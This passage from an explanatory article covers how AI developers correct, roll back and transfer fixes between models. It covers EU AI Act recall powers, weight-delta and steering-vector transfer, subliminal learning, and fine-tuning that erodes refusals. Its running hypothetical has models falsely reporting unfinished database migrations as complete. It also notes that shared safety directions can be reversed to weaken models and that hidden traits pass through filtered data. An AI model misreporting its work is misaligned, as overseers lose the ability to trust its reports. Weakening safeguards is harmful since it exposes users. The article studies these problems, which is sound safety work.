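Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first. Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards before major releases and to notify it of significant bypasses.

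The new classifier may have caused a regression of its own. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, the benchmarking group BridgeMind said that after Fable 5's return, its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and its refactoring score from 73.6 to 38.4. The group attributed the drops to filters that kept sending its tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the scores. If they are roughly right, customers lost much useful behaviour under an unchanged model name, and a negative flip rate measured only on the weights would not have shown the loss.

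### Why old versions stay or go

Anthropic was still serving Opus 4.8, so it could replace Fable 5 that evening. Keeping an older version available lets a developer move users to it during a rollback and helps investigators find out whether a failure is new. Customers who stay on the older version also avoid the negative flips of an update. The newest model may even be worse in the way that matters most to them, as GPT-6 Astra was on the UK institute's test.

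Each extra version costs money, though, because it occupies hardware even when few people use it, and the developer has to monitor it, set its filter thresholds and repeat every fix on it. Retiring it ends that work and stops the old model's failures on the developer's own servers.

Alder could therefore set a retirement date for Alder-1 instead of retraining it. But this would also end the insurer's fine-tune, so the insurer would have to fine-tune another base model and test it before the deadline. If Alder moved the insurer to Alder-2 before fixing that model, the false reports could continue. A developer can bring back a retired model if it has saved the weights.

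### What regulators can order

The US order used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the government's use of such controls on frontier models, and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. The legal question was who could have access, although the underlying concern was how well the filters worked.

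Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and the organisations using the system. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers listed uses, such as pricing life and health insurance for individuals. A general assistant that moves database records probably falls outside it.

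Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. Article 82 extends these powers to systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk, for instance to health or safety.

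Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, while the duties for high-risk systems start later.

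Under the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do both for a hosted model by switching off access, but it can't recall weights it has published.

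## Carrying a fix from one model to another

When Alder replaces Alder-2 with the corrected Alder-2.1, the other four deployments keep misreporting their migrations. Alder could reuse four things on them: the data and recipe behind the correction, the resulting change to the weights, a direction in the activations that controls the behaviour, and the corrected model's replies. Each works only if the corrected model and the model being fixed have certain things in common.

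### The data and the recipe

Alder can train Alder-1 on the prompts and honest reports it prepared for Alder-2.1. The examples are text, so the two models can differ in size, tokenizer and every weight. But Alder-1 must have the failure the examples address and be able to do what they show. A model that can't compare two row counts won't learn to report them correctly from a few thousand examples of other models doing so.

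The evidence that recipes carry over is fairly good. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose on small models also helped larger ones, although the A3 settings that suited Qwen severely lowered Llama's exam scores. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model, on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose by 10 to 36 percentage points in all five, but the earliest checkpoint reached only 45.1%, compared with about 75% for the last two.

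Alder has to pay for a new training run on every model and probably has to tune the settings each time. It should also add some of Alder-1's failures, which may differ from Alder-2's.

### The change in weights

If Alder has the weights of model A before and after a fix, it can subtract one set from the other and add the difference to model B:

$$B_{\text{new}} = B + \lambda\,(A_{\text{fixed}} - A).$$

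The number $\lambda$ scales the change, and $\lambda = 1$ adds all of it. The calculation takes minutes and involves no training. The addition is possible only if the two models have weight matrices of the same shape, and it helps only if a weight in A does the same job as the weight at the same position in B.

Two networks, A and B, each with two hidden units, show how this can go wrong. In A, unit 1 is active only for positive inputs and unit 2 only for negative ones, and an active unit outputs the absolute value of the input. A's output weights are $(3, 1)$, so it gives 3 for an input of $+1$ and 1 for an input of $-1$. B computes the same function with its units in the opposite order, so its output weights are $(1, 3)$.

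Suppose A's response to positive inputs is too strong. Adding $(-1, 0)$ changes A's weights to $(2, 1)$, which lowers its response to $+1$ from 3 to 2 and leaves its response to $-1$ unchanged. Adding the same change to B gives $(0, 3)$. B still gives 3 for $+1$, so the fault remains, and its response to $-1$, which was correct, drops to 0. No positive value of $\lambda$ helps. B needed $(0, -1)$, but nobody could have known that without finding out which of its units responds to positive inputs.

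#### Transfers between versions of Llama

Plain addition can work well between closely related models. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. This raised the 3.1 base model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own 3.1 instruction-tuned model.

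On MATH, a set of harder problems, the same model scored only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's 3.1 instruction-tuned model and 28.8% for the 3.0 one. Applying the 3.1 weight change to the 3.0 base raised that base's score from 17.3% to 44.7%. Most of the mathematical skill therefore seems to have come from the weight change, not the base. A developer who moves an old change to a new base will probably also import the old model's weaknesses.

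The method also carried over the effects of later training stages. The open-weight Tülu 3 models began as Llama 3.1 8B and went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Llama 3.0 8B scored 55.6% on GSM8K by itself. When Lin and colleagues added the change accumulated by the end of each stage, it scored 71.8%, 81.1% and 85.1% respectively.

Of the experiments, the one with languages is most like a small correction to a finished assistant. Fine-tuning the 3.0 instruction-tuned model on 16,700 Turkish examples raised its score on a Turkish exam from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the resulting change in weights to the 3.1 instruction-tuned model raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2%, without any Turkish training. The same procedure didn't help with Sinhala, where the score went from 33.0% to 32.3%, because the newer model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned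 old one.

All these tests measured abilities. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether a safety correction still works in the receiving model, or whether that model starts refusing harmless requests.

#### When addition fails

Tests on the five OLMo checkpoints show the limits of transferring a fine-tuning change between models. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, and 4 and 5 from a shorter second stage, on selected high-quality data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint and added the resulting weight change to each of the others. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

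| Checkpoint | Before | With change from 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

Checkpoint 5 gained more from checkpoint 4's change than from its own training. But checkpoint 1's change cut checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to 19.6%, so a change can fail to transfer even between snapshots of the same run. Lin and colleagues conclude that for a transfer to work, the two models must lie in a linearly connected region, which roughly means that mixing their weights in any proportion produces a model that still works well. The two Llama versions presumably meet this condition.

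Changes from checkpoints 4 and 5 didn't help any of the earlier three. A developer who fixes its newest model may therefore not be able to apply the fix to older ones, although Llama 3.0 did benefit from the 3.1 change. Further training can make up for a failed transfer. After fine-tuning on the mathematics data, the damaged version of checkpoint 5 reached 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for direct training, though it had in effect received two rounds of training.

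Alder pretrained Alder-2 afresh, so it has no reason to expect that the change from Alder-2 to Alder-2.1 would do anything sensible to Alder-1.

#### Matching the units first

Several newer methods try to translate a weight change before adding it. For one layer, the translation can take the form

$$\hat\Delta_B = R_{\text{out}}\,\Delta_A\,R_{\text{in}}^\top,$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ convert A's input and output coordinates into B's. In the two-unit example, $R_{\text{in}}$ swaps the units and turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$, which is the change B needed. The matrices needn't be square, so the models can have different widths.

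*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) aligns the input and output sides of each layer in this way. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) looks for rotations that reproduce the change's effect on the activations and reports better results than earlier methods on vision and language tasks.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few labelled examples instead. The method calculates which way each of B's weights should move to improve B's performance on those examples, and keeps only the parts of A's change that go in the same direction. In the two-unit network, this would discard the harmful $-1$ but couldn't supply the change B needs, leaving B unchanged.

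### Internal directions

A steering vector from one model generally won't work directly in another, whose activations may have a different number of dimensions or encode the same concept along other axes. To translate the vector, a developer gives both models the same harmless inputs and records their activations at one chosen layer in each. Ordinary regression then finds the matrix $W$ and constant $b$ that best predict the second model's activations from the first's:

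$$h_B \approx W h_A + b.$$

The steering vector $d$ is a shift from one activation to another, so its translation is the difference between the translated endpoints:

$$\big(W(h_A + d) + b\big) - \big(W h_A + b\big) = Wd.$$

The constant cancels, though one earlier method, in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), adds it anyway. The developer rescales $Wd$ to length 1 and searches for a strength that suits the second model. Fitting the map requires no harmful prompts, which is convenient if the second model's owner doesn't want to produce harmful replies. The map can help only if both models represent the relevant concept in some consistent way.

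A probe that detects a behaviour needs a different translation, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) explains. To use A's probe, with its score $w^\top h_A$, on B, the developer has to estimate A's activation from B's with a map in the reverse direction, $h_A \approx M h_B + c$. The score becomes

$$w^\top(M h_B + c) = (M^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c,$$

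so the new probe is $M^\top w$, and the threshold has to shift by $w^\top c$. The two translations coincide if the map is a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation of this kind to concepts that two models share and tests it on concepts left out of the fitting.

#### Results within a family

Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues showed in 2025 that learned maps could transfer safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes vectors that switch the language of a model's reply and reports transferring them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. It also reports that transferred probes worked on average without retraining.

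In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tried this on unsafe actions. A model can refuse in words and still issue the tool call that carries out the request, so they counted a violation whenever a response proposed a call that advanced a harmful request. They found a direction linked to violations in a small model, translated it for a larger model from the same family and subtracted it from the larger model's activations while it ran. Each condition had 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages.

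In two pairs of models, a direction from the 8B model lowered the larger model's violation rate, by 35.2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 7.7 points in Ministral-3-14B. Scores on an ordinary tool-use test changed by less than three points. In the third pair, Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, there was nothing to reduce, because neither model had proposed a suitable call in the 340 responses the researchers used to set the strength.

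The size of the Llama result depends on who is judging. In an audit with other language models as judges, the reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points, and two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the cases they reviewed. No person checked the labels. The direction may also be less specific than it looks. Adding it instead of subtracting it increased violations in all three larger models, as expected, but in Llama-3.1-70B a control direction made from shuffled labels increased them even more. (A direction that a company shares as a fix can evidently also serve to weaken a model.)

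Bonás and colleagues found that a translated direction was not consistently better than one computed in the larger model itself. They needed the larger model's activations to fit the map and its responses to set the strength. Someone with that much access can often find a direction in the larger model directly, so translation mainly helps when that model fails too rarely to supply examples.

#### Results across families

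Translation between models from different developers works less well. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learned which layers of one model correspond to which layers of another, then carried over a direction that controls refusal. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B changed the response to 89% of test requests in Llama-3.2-3B and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. It changed only 20% and 29% in two Qwen2.5 models.

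Simpler methods sometimes did better on the harder pairs. Matching layers by their relative depth worked in about 2% of cases within the Llama family, but in 52% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best result for that model. On Qwen2.5-3B, it worked in only 2.5%. Developers can't yet predict which method will work for a new pair.

### The corrected model's outputs

Alder can also have Alder-2.1 (the teacher) write honest reports for thousands of migration logs, then train another model (the student) to reproduce them. Training the student requires nothing from the teacher except its finished reports, so the two models don't need to share a tokenizer, an architecture or an owner.

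Arif and colleagues tested this across model families with their safety prefixes. A prefix can't be transferred directly from one model to another. One trained for Llama-2-7B would fit into Llama-3-8B, because both use 4,096 numbers per token, but the numbers would mean something different there. So they trained a new prefix for each student on text from a detoxified teacher, either from the student's own family or from another. The table shows each student's toxic rate, again the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic reply in 25. Without a prefix, all three rates were above 96%.

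| Student | Aya-23 teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-3 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-2 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 |

Teachers from other families did about as well as teachers from the student's own family, and slightly better for both Llama students. The differences between teachers don't mean much, because separate runs vary more than the teachers do. In the study's main experiment, the same-family prefix for Llama-3 left a toxic rate of 45.8%, almost twice the figure here. The student mattered more than the teacher. Aya-23's toxic rate ended up below 5% with every teacher, while Llama-3's never got below 18%.

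These tests measured toxicity but not exam scores or responses to harmless requests, so a student may have picked up a teacher's bland style along with its lower toxicity. Each prefix needed only 1,079 examples, and training ten prefixes would take less than a day on one GPU.

A student model can learn more from each example if it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token the teacher chose. But few companies give outsiders those probabilities, and this method also requires the two models' tokenizers to share at least part of their vocabulary.

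### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that aren't visible in those outputs. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

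A simplified version of their argument shows why a shared start matters. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait correspond to a small change $\Delta$. For a set of prompts on any subject, let $J$ describe how much each weight affects the output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small step of training to close that gap moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and

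$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different weights, $\Delta$ would be a change to the wrong network, as it was for model B in the two-unit example.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the effect to activations. In two open-weight models, the instruction to love an animal acted much like a steering vector, and the student learned a vector pointing the same way. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vectors worked less reliably across models. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait, but steering improved prediction between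 two versions of OLMo 3 7B.

A student model can pick up abilities from its teacher as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at counting letters reached 59.8% accuracy at the task, while the best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquired traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own. Checking a student only for the teacher's known faults could therefore miss other faults it acquired.

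#### How fragile the effect is

Replications have produced conflicting results about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. It depended on the adapter's rank and the system instructions, and vanished when they trained all the weights. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the instructions used in training, and in 13% when tested without them. A developer who tests with different instructions could wrongly conclude that nothing had transferred.

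In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also challenged the idea that teacher and student need a shared starting point. Using small models whose training histories differ in known ways, they counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. By chance, this rate would rarely exceed about 5%.

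| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

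Some transfer occurred in every condition, so a shared base isn't necessary. But a shared base made the effect many times larger in Pythia when the training data consisted only of number sequences. The strongest transfers between different models often required training the student for so long that its general language ability suffered.

The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the probabilities contain information about the animal even when the text doesn't mention it. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. The models were mostly tiny and had no post-training, and the trait was usually a favourite animal, so the figures may not apply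 to a production model with a subtler fault.

These results suggest that a developer who corrects one model with another's outputs would do better to use a teacher with a different base model and to train on plain text. In the toxicity tests, teachers from other model families worked as well as those from the same family, and they should pass on fewer hidden traits. If Alder used one fine-tune of Alder-1 to correct another, filtering the examples for bad content might not stop hidden traits from being passed on.

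### The four routes compared

| What crosses over | Access needed | Work for each further model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and recipe | The training data, and the ability to train the second model | A corrective training run, usually with new settings | Good for several failures and model families, with some bad side effects |
| Change in weights | The first model's weights before and after the fix, and the second model's weights | Minutes of arithmetic, then testing | Good for abilities between close versions; harmful between distant ones; Lin and colleagues tested no safety fixes |
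| Internal direction | Activations from both models, and control over how the second one runs | Running both models on harmless inputs, fitting a map and searching for a strength | Mixed within families and weak across them |
| Outputs | Replies from the corrected model, and the ability to train the second one | About 1.7 GPU-hours for a prefix on a 7-billion-weight model | Good across three families, but for toxicity only and from one study |

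Adding a weight change is the cheapest option, but it works only between closely related models. A developer can try it in an afternoon before paying for anything else. Alder-1 isn't closely related, so Alder would probably do best to reuse its data and add failures collected from Alder-1. Birch is unlikely to show a competitor its weights or activations, but it could accept a file of migration logs with honest reports and train Birch-5 on them without revealing anything.

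## Customer fine-tunes and downloaded copies

Suppose Alder uses its migration logs and honest reports to retrain Alder-1 and Alder-Open as well, and both corrected versions pass their tests. The insurer's fine-tune and the small firm's downloaded derivative will still report unfinished migrations as complete, because each is a separate model built from an old version. Their further training may also have weakened other safety behaviour that Alder never meant to change.

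### Where the fix has to go next

Alder could repeat the insurer's fine-tuning on the corrected Alder-1. It would need the insurer's data, consent, and help checking that the new model still writes acceptable letters. If Alder stored the fine-tune as an adapter, it could instead attach the old adapter to the corrected model, which takes minutes. But the adapter was trained to work with the old weights, so it may behave differently on the new ones.

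Either route can bring the failure back. If the letters taught the model to call every matter resolved, a version retrained on them will learn the same habit, and the old adapter still contains it. Alder therefore has to run its migration tests on the insurer's model as well as on Alder-1.

A fix for a downloaded derivative depends on a chain of three people who may not know each other. If each independently has an even chance of acting, the fix reaches the firm's server one time in eight.

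| Model | Who must act | What they need | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-1 | Alder | Its corrective data and tests | Behaviour that customers rely on |
| Insurer's fine-tune | Alder, with the insurer's consent | The insurer's letters and its own tests | The style of the letters, or the fix itself |
| Downloaded derivative | The hobbyist, then the quantizer, then the firm | News of the fix, the hobbyist's data and settings, and computers to train on | Database skills, or a fix too small to survive compression |

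### Harmless training can weaken safety

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the customer intended no harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that their work covered both the open Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

A little calculus shows how this can happen. One training step moves the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the customer's loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Let $s$ be the gradient of a second loss, which measures how badly the model handles harmful requests. The step changes that second loss by about

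$$-\eta\, s^\top g.$$

Nothing in the insurer's letters keeps $s^\top g$ positive. When it is negative, a training step that improves the letters makes the model slightly worse at refusing, and the damage can build up over many steps.

Researchers disagree about why refusals are easy to damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and that the much larger body of pretraining pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior. Similarity between datasets may also matter, since *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found in tests on Gemma 2 that safety lasted longer when the original safety data was less like the customer's data.

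#### Differences by model and method

In the broadest recent measurements of light fine-tuning, the average loss of safety is small, but results vary widely. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, trained four open models on ordinary conversations, using four methods that add or change few parameters. They gave 235 of the resulting models 330 harmful requests and measured the percentage that drew a safe reply. The average fell by 2.58 percentage points, or about nine requests, which was not statistically significant.

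| Model | Safety score before tuning | Effect of light tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9 | Most stable across methods |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1 | The only significant average loss |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9 | Small average gain |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | Large gains or losses, depending on the method |

Safety also depended on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adapters and IA³, which rescales some internal signals, tended to preserve or improve it. The two methods that train a prefix tended to reduce it, and their results varied more. A customer who chooses a prefix because it leaves every weight unchanged may therefore lose more safety than one who trains an adapter. The type of task made little difference, since models tuned on code were about as safe as models tuned on conversation.

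Changing all the weights can do far more damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that initially complied with none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, one complied with 85.7% and the other, which had received more safety training, with 59.6%. Other skills the models had recently learned declined much less. Yet *DataShield* (2026) reports no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3, but a severe loss in Qwen2.5, after training on a larger sample of the same public dataset.

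Different training settings probably explain much of this conflict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied 150 checkpoints and found that even the random seed could change a fine-tuned model's measured safety, often substantially. Alder therefore has to test each fine-tune, because it can't look up a figure for "Llama" or "Qwen" that reliably applies to a particular customer's model.

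#### Fine-tunes that people have published

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the ones people download. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared 12 public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the official instruction-tuned versions. It used 15 benchmarks to measure harmful answers, help with hacking, refusals of harmless requests and general ability.

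On average, the eight Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety and 4.8 points lower on hacking misuse. One of the eight is the raw pretrained model, which never had the safety training. Excluding that model, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points. The Qwen derivatives' average safety score hardly changed, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. General ability dropped by more than nine points in both families.

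The sample is small, favours well-documented models and includes some that people had deliberately made less safe, so these averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. They do show that a firm testing only for harmful answers would have missed most of what went wrong with Qwen.

### Repairing a fine-tune on the host's servers

A host that trains models for customers can protect safety during the training or repair it afterwards. The simplest method mixes safety examples into the customer's data. In the notation above, each step becomes $-\eta(g + \mu s)$, where $\mu$ is the weight on the safety examples, and the safety loss changes by about

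$$-\eta\,(s^\top g + \mu\|s\|^2).$$

If $s^\top g = -2$ and $\|s\|^2 = 4$, any $\mu$ above 0.5 turns the damage into an improvement. The host can also remove risky examples from the customer's data. In the *DataShield* tests, removing the riskiest 20% made the tuned models safer, though some were still much less safe than before tuning.

Other methods restrict the direction in which the weights can move. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes one called AsFT, which first calculates the alignment direction $d$, the difference between the weights of the safety-trained model and those of the pretrained model it came from. It then splits each update $u$ into two parts,

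$$u = \frac{d^\top u}{\|d\|^2}\,d + u_\perp,$$

and suppresses $u_\perp$, the part at right angles to $d$. The idea is that a model stays safe within a narrow region along $d$ and quickly leaves it by moving sideways. Safe LoRA applies a similar restriction after the training has finished. Both can hurt the customer's task if the task needs the part of the update that they suppress.

A third approach lets the customer's training run normally and adds safety back afterwards. RESTA, for example, subtracts the weights of a deliberately unsafe copy from those of the original model and adds the difference to the fine-tune:

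$$\theta_{\text{deployed}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

As described earlier, this method adds weight changes from one model to another that shares its parent. It is hard to choose one strength, $\lambda$, that suits every customer. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tried a range of strengths on two fine-tunes of the same model, one trained on harmful data and the other on harmless dialogue summaries. Raising the strength increased the first model's safety rate from 10.5% to 74.4% but cut the second model's summary score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

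#### How TRACE trains a reusable patch

TRACE tries to avoid that choice by training the patch to work on models that have drifted by different amounts. The patch is a low-rank adapter, and the host trains one for each base model before any customer arrives:

1. With the patch switched off, the host trains a copy of the base model for one step on harmful examples and ordinary tasks. This imitates a customer's fine-tuning.
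2. It freezes that copy, switches the patch on and trains only the patch for one step, on refusals and ordinary tasks.
3. It repeats the two steps many times, so that the patch has to work on an increasingly damaged model.

If $\theta_t$ is the damaged model at step $t$ and $\phi$ is the patch, the second step is

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi L(\theta_t + \phi_{t-1}),$$

where the loss $L$ covers both the refusals and the tasks. When a real customer's training finishes, the host adds the final patch to the result. It doesn't need to see the customer's data again or tune a strength.

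Li and colleagues compared TRACE with six other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. RESTA and EnchTable add a weight difference, while Safe LoRA and SafeDelta restrict the customer's update. OneShot briefly retrains the finished model on safety data, and SPF acts during the customer's training. The table gives the Llama results in percent. The first two columns show the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, and the last shows scores on summaries, database queries and mathematics.

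| Method | Safe replies after training on harmful data (three datasets) | Safe replies after mixed data (three tasks) | Task scores after mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10–18 | 11–20 | 47 / 76 / 40 |
| RESTA | 8–99 | 13–21 | 48 / 76 / 43 |
| EnchTable | 10–100 | 14–22 | 48 / 77 / 43 |
| Safe LoRA | 8–23 | 83–93 | 8 / 49 / 33 |
| SafeDelta | 12–18 | 98 | 37 / 69 / 2 |
| SPF | 10–11 | 15–20 | 45 / 67 / 29 |
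| OneShot | 13–100 | 33–47 | 47 / 75 / 40 |
| TRACE | 100 | 98–100 | 47 / 77 / 40 |

TRACE's advantage was clearest after purely harmful training, where its safety rate reached 100% on both models. SafeDelta matched or beat TRACE's safety rate in four of the six mixed cases, including all three on Qwen, but it lowered the task score in five of the six. TRACE never changed a task score by more than 1.7 points. Its safety rate also stayed high when the customer trained for longer, and the lowest was 98.7% after 30 passes over the data.

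The design depends on the repeated damage and repair. When Li and colleagues trained the patch only on the undamaged model, the safety rate was 16%, and when they used only the most damaged version, it was 9%, about the same as with no patch. When they left ordinary tasks out of either step, the patch made the model repeat the same tokens. Preparing a patch took about 21 minutes on their hardware, and adding it to a fine-tune took 0.41 seconds, so a host with thousands of customers could repair all their fine-tunes in an afternoon.

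#### What the TRACE tests leave open

Li and colleagues mostly tested the patch for customers whose data contained harmful examples. For customers with only harmless data, like the insurer, they reported how well the patched model did the task, but not how much safety it had lost or regained. The patch should work for these customers too, since the damage is probably milder, but that is a guess.

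A bigger gap is that the study didn't test whether the patched model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is where steering did most of its damage in PatchBench. Over-refusal is a concern because every harmful example in the patch's training had the same one-sentence refusal as its answer. The stable task scores show only that the model doesn't refuse everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they restored clear refusals but not the original model's finer judgement. They also tested only two models, of similar size, and didn't test the patch against customers who adapt their training to defeat it.

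TRACE restores refusals, so as it stands it wouldn't correct the false migration reports. Alder could try the same procedure with different data. It would imitate customers whose letters always announce success, and train the patch on honest reports. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure on this kind of failure.

### A patch that the firm can apply itself

The firm running the downloaded derivative can't rely on Alder to add anything to the model's weights. Han and Takahashi designed their patch for organisations like this one. The organisation identifies which base model its copy came from, loads a ready-made adapter for that family, and then decides whether to use or reject the patched model.

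To make the adapter, they run the official instruction-tuned model on harmful and harmless prompts and find a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates the two sets of activations. They then change each chosen weight matrix $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W).$$

For an input $x$, the layer's old output is $y = Wx$ and its new output is $y + \lambda v (v^\top y)$. The change multiplies the part of the output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda$ and leaves the rest the same. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the layer's safety signal is 20% stronger. One version of the calculation took a minute or two on a single older GPU.

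On the Llama derivatives, the patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, with little effect on over-refusal or general ability. Across all four measures, it recovered about 55% of the loss, compared with about 36% on the Qwen derivatives. Fine-tuning had hardly reduced Qwen's safety, and the actual problems were over-refusal and general ability. The patch improved safety, but with a sharper trade-off against those two. A firm with a Qwen derivative might reasonably leave it unpatched.

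The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the direction, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar requests. Someone could also reverse the adapter to weaken a model, as they could with a shared steering direction.

### Why publication can't be undone

Deleting a published model's page does not remove existing copies, and their owners can upload them elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model.

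Filters give little protection either, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Alder could require a filter in the licence for Alder-Open, but it would have no logs to check for compliance.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess all the models that others might make from a release, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. Few developers appear to do this. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have been released with results from hostile fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, according to OpenAI, those fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's high-capability thresholds.

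### Safeguards meant to survive later training

The developer of an open model can't control what happens after release, so it has to put any lasting protection into the weights beforehand. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove and to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

#### Stronger refusals

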